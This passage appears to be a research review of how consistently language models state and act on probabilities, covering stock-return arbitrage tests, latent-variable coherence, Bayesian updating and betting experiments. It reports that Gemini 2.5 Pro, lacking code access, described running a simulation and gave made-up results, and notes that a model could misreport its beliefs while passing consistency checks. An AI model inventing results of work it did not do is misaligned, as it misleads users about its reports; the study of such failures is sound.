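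Averaging repeated answers can't increase the mean guaranteed profit, because the distance to the coherent set is a convex function, so the distance of an average is never more than the average distance. Here the answers varied so little that averaging improved coherence only modestly. Random variation therefore isn't the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about stocks, though it may have been for o1-mini on the ten checks.

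Asking a model for several estimates in a single answer is a different technique and may reduce accuracy. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), models solved problems with a known correct probability. Asking them to weight each of their estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

### More information, less coherence

Andrews and Sarkar next varied what GPT-OSS-120B read before each question and how many questions it answered at a time. All the changes in this table are statistically significant, except that they give no test for the last one, where almost no incoherence remained:

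| Change to the prompt | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Adding the share of the 60 returns in each bin | Lower |
| Adding a forecasting procedure | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Asking about an event together with its negation | Lower |
| Asking about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

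Surprisingly, the forecasting procedure made things worse. It required the model to count the returns in each bin, use each bin's share as a starting estimate, and then adjust the estimates using its own judgement and the order of the returns. Perhaps the last step caused the problem, since the model had to make the adjustment separately in each of 14 sessions. Giving the model the shares helped, as one would expect if some of the errors came from miscounting.

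A headline also gives the model a reason to depart from the counts. GPT-5.1 ran separate news searches, but GPT-OSS-120B read the same headline in all 14 sessions, so news can reduce coherence even when it doesn't vary between questions. This matters for ordinary use because people who ask about a stock normally name it and may well mention the news.

### Coffee, batteries and gut feelings

Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Arbitrage profit rose most with an optimistic note and with one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. It also rose significantly with notes about being scared, having savings invested in the company, having had coffee, and having a phone battery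 at 70%. They do not list the seventh note, about a love of gambling, among those with a significant effect.

Some remarks increased the profit about tenfold. A small shift in the answers is enough to produce an increase of that size. Suppose the gut-feeling remark moves each answer a twentieth of the way towards 70%. An answer of 30% becomes 32%, a difference that a user who asked only one question would hardly notice. But if the four bins totalled 100% before, they now total 109%, and an opponent who sells a quarter of a contract on each makes 0.0225, more than ten times the original 0.0021.

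Anchoring is psychologists' term for a pull towards an arbitrary number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models with low confidence in their answers remain susceptible to anchoring even when those answers are accurate. A model has little basis for confidence about tomorrow's return on an unnamed stock, so anchoring may be stronger here than on factual questions.

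Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that some of the notes might be informative, since a person's optimism about a stock may have some basis. An optimistic note could therefore justify different forecasts, but a coherent forecaster would still raise the probability of a gain only by lowering the probability of a loss.

### Questions that depend on each other

Andrews and Sarkar also showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each, plus 16 about the pair, such as the chance that both would fall in their lowest bins. Even its answers to the 14 questions about each stock were less coherent than when it had seen only that stock. Including the 16 joint questions raised the mean profit by another 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original test.

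Joint questions about returns on several days also raised the profit. The results for different numbers of days are hard to compare, because the introduction to each prompt gave the number of days the forecast covered, and changing that number also changed the answers about the next day. Next-day forecasts were more coherent when the introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two, for no obvious reason.

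Extra questions can only help the opponent, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, including four about the bins for stock A. In a "linked" set, the other four split one of those bins according to what stock B did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that bin. In a "dispersed" set, each of the other four concerned a different bin, so no bin was fully split. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for dispersed sets. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.0021.

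This shows that the number of questions isn't the whole explanation, but not that linked questions are harder for GPT-OSS-120B to answer. A linked set also contains an extra equation that coherent answers must satisfy, so equally inaccurate answers could look more coherent in a dispersed set, where fewer rules apply.

### Asking everything at once

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, the remaining incoherence was about what rounding would produce. Filbry and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they asked Gemini and Gemma related questions in a single chat. Asking questions together doesn't always help, though, since pairing less closely related events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

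Jhang, who designed a comparison of separate and joint questions about conjunctions, points out that asking the questions together makes the probability rule visible in the prompt. A model given all four bins can make their probabilities total 100% before it answers, but it might still give a different probability for one bin if asked about that bin alone. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to request forecasts in sets of 14.

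The approach also works for events nobody can check yet. The researchers asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years after the original date, assuming the stock was still listed. The mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the figure for the next day. If GPT-OSS-120B usually counts past returns, it may rely on them less for a day ten years away, though the longer and more complicated questions could also explain the larger profit.

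### How far the results reach

All these experiments concern scaled stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar tested the prompt variations only on GPT-OSS-120B. They chose this model because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials on other data. A headline or a remark about coffee might affect a less coherent model differently, and the ranking of the fifteen models might change with the prompt.

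Contradictory probabilities do not seem to be specific to stock returns. Li and colleagues also gave three-label items on another subject to Jev, the decision model that failed the edited conjunction problems. When they asked about each label separately, the three probabilities totalled 1.14 on average rather than 1. At fixed prices, an opponent would be guaranteed a profit of about 0.047 per contract traded, more than twenty times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B.

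Bad forecasts can also yield a low arbitrage profit. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cautions that larger models may seem more coherent partly because they have become "more confidently degenerate", and that exploitability alone can't distinguish this from real improvement. The Brier scores make this explanation unlikely for Andrews and Sarkar's models. A forecaster who was always certain of one bin, and was right 35% of the time, would score 0.37, far worse than any of them.

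The profit also does not measure calibration. Kato notes that Andrews and Sarkar provide no theoretical link between the two. Kato's rain forecaster was calibrated on each question but never coherent.

Nobody could trade against these forecasts, and Andrews and Sarkar present the profits only as a measure of incoherence. In a real market, a trading fee of a quarter of a cent on each $1 contract would cancel the average profit from GPT-OSS-120B but barely reduce the 20 cents from Mistral Small 3.2.

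## Probabilities inferred from evidence

Andrews and Sarkar's questions had a simple relation: each range of returns was made up of smaller ranges. Many ordinary questions depend on something unstated. For example, if a newspaper reports that a factory will close, the probability of the closure depends partly on whether the newspaper is careful, which a reader must infer from its past reports. The law of total probability requires a coherent forecaster's answer about the factory to agree with her answers about the newspaper.

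*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven recent models meet this requirement. A latent variable is an unstated fact that affects the answer, such as how careful the newspaper is. The test grew out of a proposal by LawZero, an AI safety organisation, for Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities but not pursue goals. Such a system could answer a question directly or average over possible explanations of the evidence, and LawZero's training method penalises inconsistency among its probabilities. The seven models were not trained this way.

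### Newspapers, pumps and batteries

In one of Potash's items, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The item states that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, that 65% of sources are careful, and that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. It also gives the number of each source's past reports that were correct. One source, the Gazette, now reports that the plant will stay open.

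From this information, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Its overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for all five probabilities in separate sessions.

The items come in four families:

| Family | What the model reads | What it must take into account |
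|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim, with each source's track record | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine, and how often each fault causes each symptom | Which of three faults is present |
| Causal | Counts of batteries by production line, charging method and outcome | The production line |
| HoVer | Reports on the separate parts of a longer claim | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

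HoVer is an existing collection of claims that take several facts to check. One claim is roughly that a certain publisher is headquartered in a certain building and publishes a certain author who writes about the Cold War. The whole claim is true only if every part is. Potash used language models to split such claims into parts and replace the real names with invented ones, so that the tested models could not answer from memory.

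The causal items ask what would happen if someone imposed a charging method. In one example, 59.8% of the slowly charged batteries kept most of their capacity. But technicians had mostly used slow charging on a newer production line, whose batteries lasted longer anyway. The back-door adjustment, which weights each line's result for slow charging by that line's share of all the batteries, gives the correct answer, 52.6%.

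The other three families each have one version that states every probability and another that uses words like "usually" and "most". The verbal items still have a correct answer, calculated from the hidden numbers used to generate them.

### Measuring the gap

Potash measured disagreements in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a model gives a source a 0.3 chance of being careful, and gives a claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is not. These answers imply a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 for the claim. If the model says 0.65 when asked directly, the gap is:

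log(0.65/0.35) − log(0.55/0.45) = 0.619 − 0.201 = 0.418

The gap is positive because the direct answer is higher than the one the other answers imply. Like the market-maker measure of Paleka and colleagues, log-odds give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so Potash raised answers below 1% to 1% and lowered answers above 99% to 99%.

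A gap could mean that a model's judgements conflict, or only that its answers vary with the wording. To tell these apart, Potash phrased some questions three ways, as "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose the gaps on one question are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while on another they are −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The first question shows persistent incoherence, because the direct answer is too high under every wording. The second shows only rewording noise, which averaging the answers would remove.

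Even a coherent model's three gaps would rarely average exactly zero, so Potash subtracted the noise one would expect to remain. If the gaps on a question vary around their true value with variance σ², the average of three has variance σ²/3. The measure of persistent incoherence is therefore:

√(average of the squared three-wording means − σ²/3)

If the quantity under the root is negative, the result is zero. For the first question alone, where σ² is 0.01, the formula gives √(0.16 − 0.0033), or about 0.40. It gives zero for the second question. Potash asked each wording only once, so "rewording noise" also includes any variation that would have appeared even with the same wording.

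### Seven models

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and tokens measure how much a model reasoned before answering:

| Model | Average size of gap | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
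| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, the difference was 6.1 points. DeepSeek's persistent incoherence is larger than its average gap because that measure squares the gaps, which gives more weight to a few large ones. On most items, DeepSeek's answers agreed almost exactly.

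Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but Potash concludes that GLM's answers were mostly unstable while Gemini's were inconsistent. Repeating a question would therefore help with GLM but not with Gemini, which matters for any system that combines many of a model's judgements. However, the confidence intervals for the two models overlap considerably. The evidence is also thin, because Potash's paper is a single-author preprint whose main comparison uses 90 items that all seven models answered, and its estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57 items.

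### Where the answers conflict

When a source or diagnostic item stated every probability, no model's average gap was above 0.055. This is unsurprising, because a model that calculates every answer correctly will also be coherent. Gaps were larger on verbal items, but turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty. Gemini's average gap was 0.08 on the verbal diagnostic items and 0.64 on the verbal HoVer items, which combine several claims. Haiku's averages were 0.11 and 0.80. GPT-6.1 Sol's average on the verbal HoVer items was 0.16.

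Forty of the 90 items were HoVer items, so a test with fewer of them would have made Haiku look much more coherent. On the HoVer items that stated every probability, Haiku's average gap was 0.38, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Working through several linked claims therefore seems difficult for some models even without vague language.

The models failed only twice on the causal items, both times on the same item. DeepSeek and GLM each gave the right numbers for both production lines but did not use them in one direct answer. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity, although its other answers implied the correct figure of 60.5%.

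The models also passed the simplest check, as their probabilities for the possible states of a latent variable typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. GPT-5.1 did far worse when forecasting an event and its negation. The most likely reason is that Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, whereas GPT-5.1 had to search for its own. Good results on Potash's test therefore don't show that a model's ordinary forecasts are coherent.

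### Haiku and Gemini lean opposite ways

A HoVer claim is a conjunction, so the direction of the gap can show whether models overestimate conjunctions as people do in the Linda problem. On the items with stated probabilities, Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.22 too high compared with its answers about the parts. Gemini's were 0.32 too low on the verbal items. If all language models had learned the same human-like bias, or worked like the Bayesian Sampler, they would probably err in the same direction on the same items.

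Even Haiku's errors may not be of the human kind. When its direct answer differed by more than 0.5 from the probability implied by its answers about the latent variable, the implied probability was further from the truth 72% of the time. So Haiku may have misjudged the parts more than it overrated the whole. The samples are small, and Potash calls the breakdowns by item type only suggestive. Most of the persistent incoherence also varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not remove it.

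### Large gaps and wrong answers

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were between two and five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1. Some of this is automatic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. A large gap is still a useful warning, because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. However, only two of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and four of Claude Opus 5.5's had gaps above 0.5, which is too few to say much about large gaps in those two models.

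A gap between the direct and implied probabilities doesn't show which one to trust. When a model's answers conflicted badly, the implied probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 38% of the time for DeepSeek. Over all the items, the estimate made through the latent variable was more accurate than the direct answer less than half the time for every model. Always using the indirect estimate would therefore correct some of Gemini's mistakes but introduce new ones for DeepSeek.

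Longer reasoning did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant. Across these wordings, the length of a model's reasoning had little or no correlation with its coherence (between −0.08 and 0.13).

All seven models reasoned before answering, so this doesn't mean that reasoning is useless. Filbry and colleagues, who also tested coherence on forecasting questions, switched reasoning on and off and found a large difference on inference problems.

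### Three ways to lose a bet

Before those problems, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' answers could count as probabilities at all. They looked for three kinds of Dutch book, one for each of the rules described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in separate chats, provided an example of each:

| Kind | First question | Second question | Sure loss per pair of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
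| Same event, described differently | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027: 3% | A death toll in four figures: 10% | 0.07 |
| Nested events | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% | 0.20 |
| Probabilities that must sum to one | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% | 0.23 |

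Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B made similar mistakes. Gemma gave the two Taiwan questions probabilities of 15% and 80%, which add up to 95%. Qwen gave them 20% and 90%, which add up to 110%. The third model's total was also above 100%.

The three failure rates are hard to compare. Each nested scenario had six thresholds, and a single pair in the wrong order counted as a failure, so an erratic model had many chances to fail. Also, some of the paired descriptions are not equivalent. In one pair, courts "block" restrictions on postal ballots in one description and "strike down" those restrictions in the other, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

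Gemini and Gemma were mostly coherent within a single chat, so the researchers judged it reasonable to give a model all the evidence in one chat and treat its answer as a probability distribution.

### Identifying an invented protein

In ProteinWorld, the main inference task, a model must work out which of several fictional proteins is present. It receives the initial probability of each protein, a description of how each protein's properties vary, and the results of experiments. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer by multiplying each protein's initial probability by the likelihood of the observed results if that protein were present, then rescaling the products to sum to 1.

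In a small example with four equally probable proteins, an experiment measures one property as −1.47. This property averages −0.78 for Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase, and the likelihoods of the result are 0.354 and 0.012. The likelihoods for the other two proteins are practically zero, so the probability of Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly ranked Xylocorein first but gave it a probability of only 0.643, leaving 0.357 for Nebulase. With reasoning, it gave the correct probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033.

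The full test used eight proteins in each of five invented worlds. A second task was the game of 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. Like Potash's test, this task compares a model with itself, because the researchers calculated the correct probabilities from the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer.

Without reasoning, all five models in these tests deviated greatly from Bayes' rule on both tasks. By the end, they assigned the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did a program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. Reasoning greatly reduced the errors of the three models that offered it. Gemma 4 31B matched the program on the proteins and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

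On the protein problems, the models often reached the correct answer and then kept checking their arithmetic for thousands of tokens. If Potash's models did the same, much of their extra reasoning would not have changed their answers, so the length of their reasoning might not predict their coherence.

A harder version has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so they have to be estimated, for example by simulating the experiment many times. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without being told. On one such problem, it gave these probabilities:

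| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

When Gemini could only reason, it described running a simulation it had no way to run and reported made-up results. When told not to simulate, it gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. This mistake is especially bad when more evidence is coming, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came within about 1.4 percentage points of every correct probability.

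These four distributions all sum to about 100%, so checking the sum would not have separated the invented results from the good ones. The inference tests used fairly small open models, plus Gemini, which was tested only on the harder version.

### How far to move

Evidence outside such tests rarely comes with exact likelihoods, and it usually arrives in pieces. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven older open models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, handle such evidence. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 tosses of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted the next. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in t tosses, is (1 + h)/(2 + t). After eight heads in ten tosses, this is 0.75.

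The models' probabilities mostly moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Samanta and colleagues used the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, and the models might have given different numbers if asked to state their probabilities.

Some measures cannot detect this kind of error. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares the change in a model's log-odds with the change implied by its own likelihoods, and scores the model by the correlation between the two. A model that always updated by exactly half the correct amount would therefore get a perfect score.

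In another BayesBench task, a model had to infer from someone's film ratings what type of viewer they were, and then predict their rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predictions did not reliably improve. This resembles the failures on Potash's HoVer items, where a model can also judge the unstated fact reasonably well and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

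### Are revisions predictable?

Researchers can also test how a model revises its probabilities when nobody knows the correct ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and expects a poll tomorrow that is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good poll would raise her forecast to 75%, a bad one must lower it to 45%, because the law of total probability requires the two to average 60%. She therefore should not expect her forecast to rise. If she does, she should raise it today. Otherwise someone could buy contracts from her now and expect to sell them back at a higher price, although the trade would be profitable only on average, whereas a Dutch book guarantees a profit.

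Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it by fitting a straight line:

revision = a + M × initial probability

M should be zero. If it is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern the researchers call entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o estimated the probability expressed in each step.

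M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. The effect was small on forecasting questions, where M averaged 0.037. At that rate, a forecast that starts at 80% moves up about two points more per step, on average, than one that starts at 30%. But this difference can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. M averaged 0.103 for disputed opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, no result differed significantly from zero.

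A positive M can reflect good reasoning rather than stubbornness if a model's first answers are too cautious. For example, if a model says 60% when the evidence justifies 80%, good reasoning will move its answer further from 50%. Such revisions should improve accuracy. He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate where M was further from zero, which counts against this explanation. However, they compared different combinations of models and instructions, not the same forecasts before and after revision. They also gave the models no new evidence between steps on these questions, so the test concerns how models develop their own arguments.

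*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when models received new data. Five leading models chose experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis, and saw the results after each round. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated how probable they considered each option. On average, the models overreacted to the data, lowering high probabilities and raising low ones by more than they should have. The largest changes came after the first results. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the chemical names and descriptions, so it did not depend on the models' knowledge of chemistry.

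Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the original score. Suppose a model's probability stays at 0.6, but the reader misjudges the first value as 0.7 or 0.5 and gets the second right. The probability will seem to fall or rise to 0.6, so the model will seem to overreact. The models still overreacted after the correction. Because the flaw normally biases the score towards overreaction, it can't explain the entrenchment found by He and colleagues, and their true values of M may have been somewhat higher than they reported.

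The two results are compatible if models hold on to their first opinion when reasoning alone but give too much weight to new data. Akke and colleagues found something similar in the experiments the models chose, which were unusually close to those already in the prompt. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so a direct test would have to give the same models the same questions with and without new data.

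## Whether models bet in line with their stated probabilities

The profits in the preceding sections were calculated on the assumption that a model would trade at the probabilities it states. If its choices don't match those probabilities, it might refuse the losing trades, or it might lose money even though its stated probabilities are coherent.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, revise their probabilities and whether they act on those probabilities.

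### Updating on medical records

The updating experiment used 767 records of patients tested for diabetes. The researchers showed a model some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. For example, a model that starts at 30% and considers the new measurements 2.5 times as likely with diabetes as without should move to 52%.

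The mean squared difference between the actual and calculated answers was 0.06 for Llama, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A constant difference of 24 percentage points would give a score of 0.06, and a constant difference of 50 points would give 0.25. For every model except GPT-4o, answers based on all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less accurately than answers based on some of them.

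The form of the question may explain part of this. The models often refused to state a medical probability, so the researchers asked them to answer T or F and used the probability they assigned to T as the first token. A doctor who puts a patient's risk of diabetes at 60% would classify her as diabetic every time if she had to choose one label. A first-token probability near 100% can therefore reflect certainty about which label to choose, even when the model's estimate of the risk is much lower.

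### Betting against the crowd

For the betting experiment, Pal and colleagues used 366 Metaculus questions that opened in 2025 or later. They measured each model's belief as a stated probability and as a first-token probability. They then gave the model $100, presented the crowd's probability as a market price, and told it to bet.

They used two goals, maximising expected winnings and maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Under the first, a model should bet everything on the side priced below its own estimate. Under the second, it should follow the Kelly criterion, which bets a larger share of wealth when the price is further from the estimate. If the model gives "yes" a probability p and the price m is lower, it should bet a share (p − m)/(1 − m) on "yes". With an estimate of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, that is about $18.30 out of $100.

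Under every combination of goal and belief measure, each model bet on the side its measured belief favoured at most 79% of the time. Many of the stronger models, including the GPT models, bet against their beliefs on most questions. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet given their beliefs than a bet of zero would have been.

Random variation can't explain a model that bets the wrong way on most questions, because a model that picked sides at random would be right about half the time. Deferring to the crowd doesn't explain it either. If a model gives a probability of 40% and is then shown a price of 70%, it might reasonably raise its estimate to 60%, but it should still bet on "no". If it raises its estimate to 70%, neither side has a higher expected return, though the instructions required it to bet.

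Some models may have backed the outcome they thought likelier instead of the one that was underpriced. If a model gives an event a 20% chance and the price is 10%, "yes" is the better bet even though "no" will probably win. Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could work out good bets on a fair coin, with heads priced at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time. But neither side of a fair coin is likelier, so this test could not have revealed a habit of backing the likelier side.

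The prompts also differed. In the coin prompt printed in the paper, one example ends in a bet on "yes" and another in a bet on "no". The printed prompt for the Metaculus questions has only one example, which ends in a bet on "yes". A model that copied this example would often bet against its own estimate. Each model mostly chose the same sides under both goals, with correlations of around 85% to 90%, so its bets evidently depended on something stable, even if that wasn't the measured belief. Copying the example might also help explain this consistency.

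### Do better forecasters bet more consistently?

Pal and colleagues ranked the seven models by consistency and compared this ranking with their accuracy and calibration. For betting, they measured accuracy and calibration on 127 other Metaculus questions whose answers were known. A positive number means that the more consistent models were also the more accurate or better calibrated ones:

| Kind of consistency | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with calibration |
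|---|---|---|
| Updating by Bayes' rule | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bets and first-token probabilities, expected winnings | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Bets and first-token probabilities, logarithmic goal | 0.64 | −0.25 |
| Bets and stated probabilities, expected winnings | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Bets and stated probabilities, logarithmic goal | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The researchers highlight the negative correlations, which suggest that better calibrated models bet against their beliefs more. But with only seven models, a rank correlation must be above about 0.79 or below −0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the betting correlations is. The table gives no good reason to trust a well-calibrated model to bet on its beliefs, but it doesn't show that calibration makes betting worse. The two correlations for updating are significant, though they are partly automatic because the measures of consistency, accuracy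 and calibration all use the same second answers.

Pal and colleagues also challenged the models' answers to see whether the models defended the ones they were most confident in. On short factual questions, Llama's result depended on how the researchers measured confidence. The correlation between confidence and sticking to an answer was 0.64 when they used the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed, but −0.89 when they used first-token probabilities. A model can therefore appear to act against its beliefs because of how researchers measured those beliefs.

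### Contradictions within a single reply

One way to avoid that problem is to ask for the probability and the decision together. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models and 200 cases drawn from 20 datasets. In one case, a model reads about a student's grades and must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if it thinks the risk of dropping out is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

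When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the share to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. Much of the inconsistency in these models therefore seems to come from skipping the arithmetic.

The models also changed their probabilities when they saw the payoffs, even though the evidence was the same. When they answered without reasoning, the shift was equivalent to 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would produce. Such a model may therefore give a different probability once it is offered a bet.

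*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models act on their stated confidence when they can either answer a question or abstain. The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer when its confidence is above 9% at the lowest penalty, but only when it is above 99% at the highest. The models' decisions to answer or abstain did not change significantly with the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't either, but it shouldn't, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

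The size of a model's bets can indicate something about its confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with fictional coins, answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were correct about 99% of the time, while answers backed by tiny bets were much less reliable. This doesn't show that the bets matched any probabilities the models would have stated.

### When a stated probability can't be the belief

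Judging whether a decision fits a stated probability normally requires knowing what the decision-maker wants. A doctor who orders a test for a patient with a 5% risk of illness may just be cautious. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two conditions that apply whatever the model's preferences are, as long as those preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

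One condition is that the stated probability must reflect all the information about the outcome that affects the model's choice. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60. The disease is more common among the patients it diagnosed, so the model must have used information that it left out of the 30% estimate.

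The other condition is that how often a model chooses an action must move in only one direction as its stated probability rises. Suppose a model diagnoses 20% of the patients it gives a 10% risk, 60% of those it gives a 40% risk, and 30% of those it gives an 80% risk. No fixed preference between diagnosing and not diagnosing would make its rate of diagnosis rise and then fall.

If either condition fails, the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind the choices, even allowing for random mistakes. If both hold, some roughly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same choices. That doesn't prove the model holds them, and the researchers point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could meet both conditions while misreporting its beliefs.

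The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, each with 200 patients. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used statistical models of feverish and crying children, built by a paediatrician. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

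The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, but only 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The second condition clearly failed in only one combination, Llama on the fever task.

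These failures could result from random error rather than concealment. If a model's answers vary randomly around a stable belief, its stated probability and its decision are both imprecise measurements of that belief, and the two together are more informative than either alone.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this kind of random variation in their test. They assume that a model has one degree of belief about each case and expresses it imperfectly in every answer, and they check how well that degree of belief predicts what the model does.

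They used three topics: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. Each topic had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts about the same event. Three of the prompts asked for a probability or a rating of likelihood, and the other thirteen asked for a yes/no decision.

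Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, each describing the same choice differently. Here p is the probability that the patient has kidney disease:

| Description | Instruction | A coherent model says yes when |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p is at least 1/3 |
| Costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient | 2p is at least 1 − p, so p is at least 1/3 |
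| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not | 2p − (1 − p) is at least 0, so p is at least 1/3 |

The other sets used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

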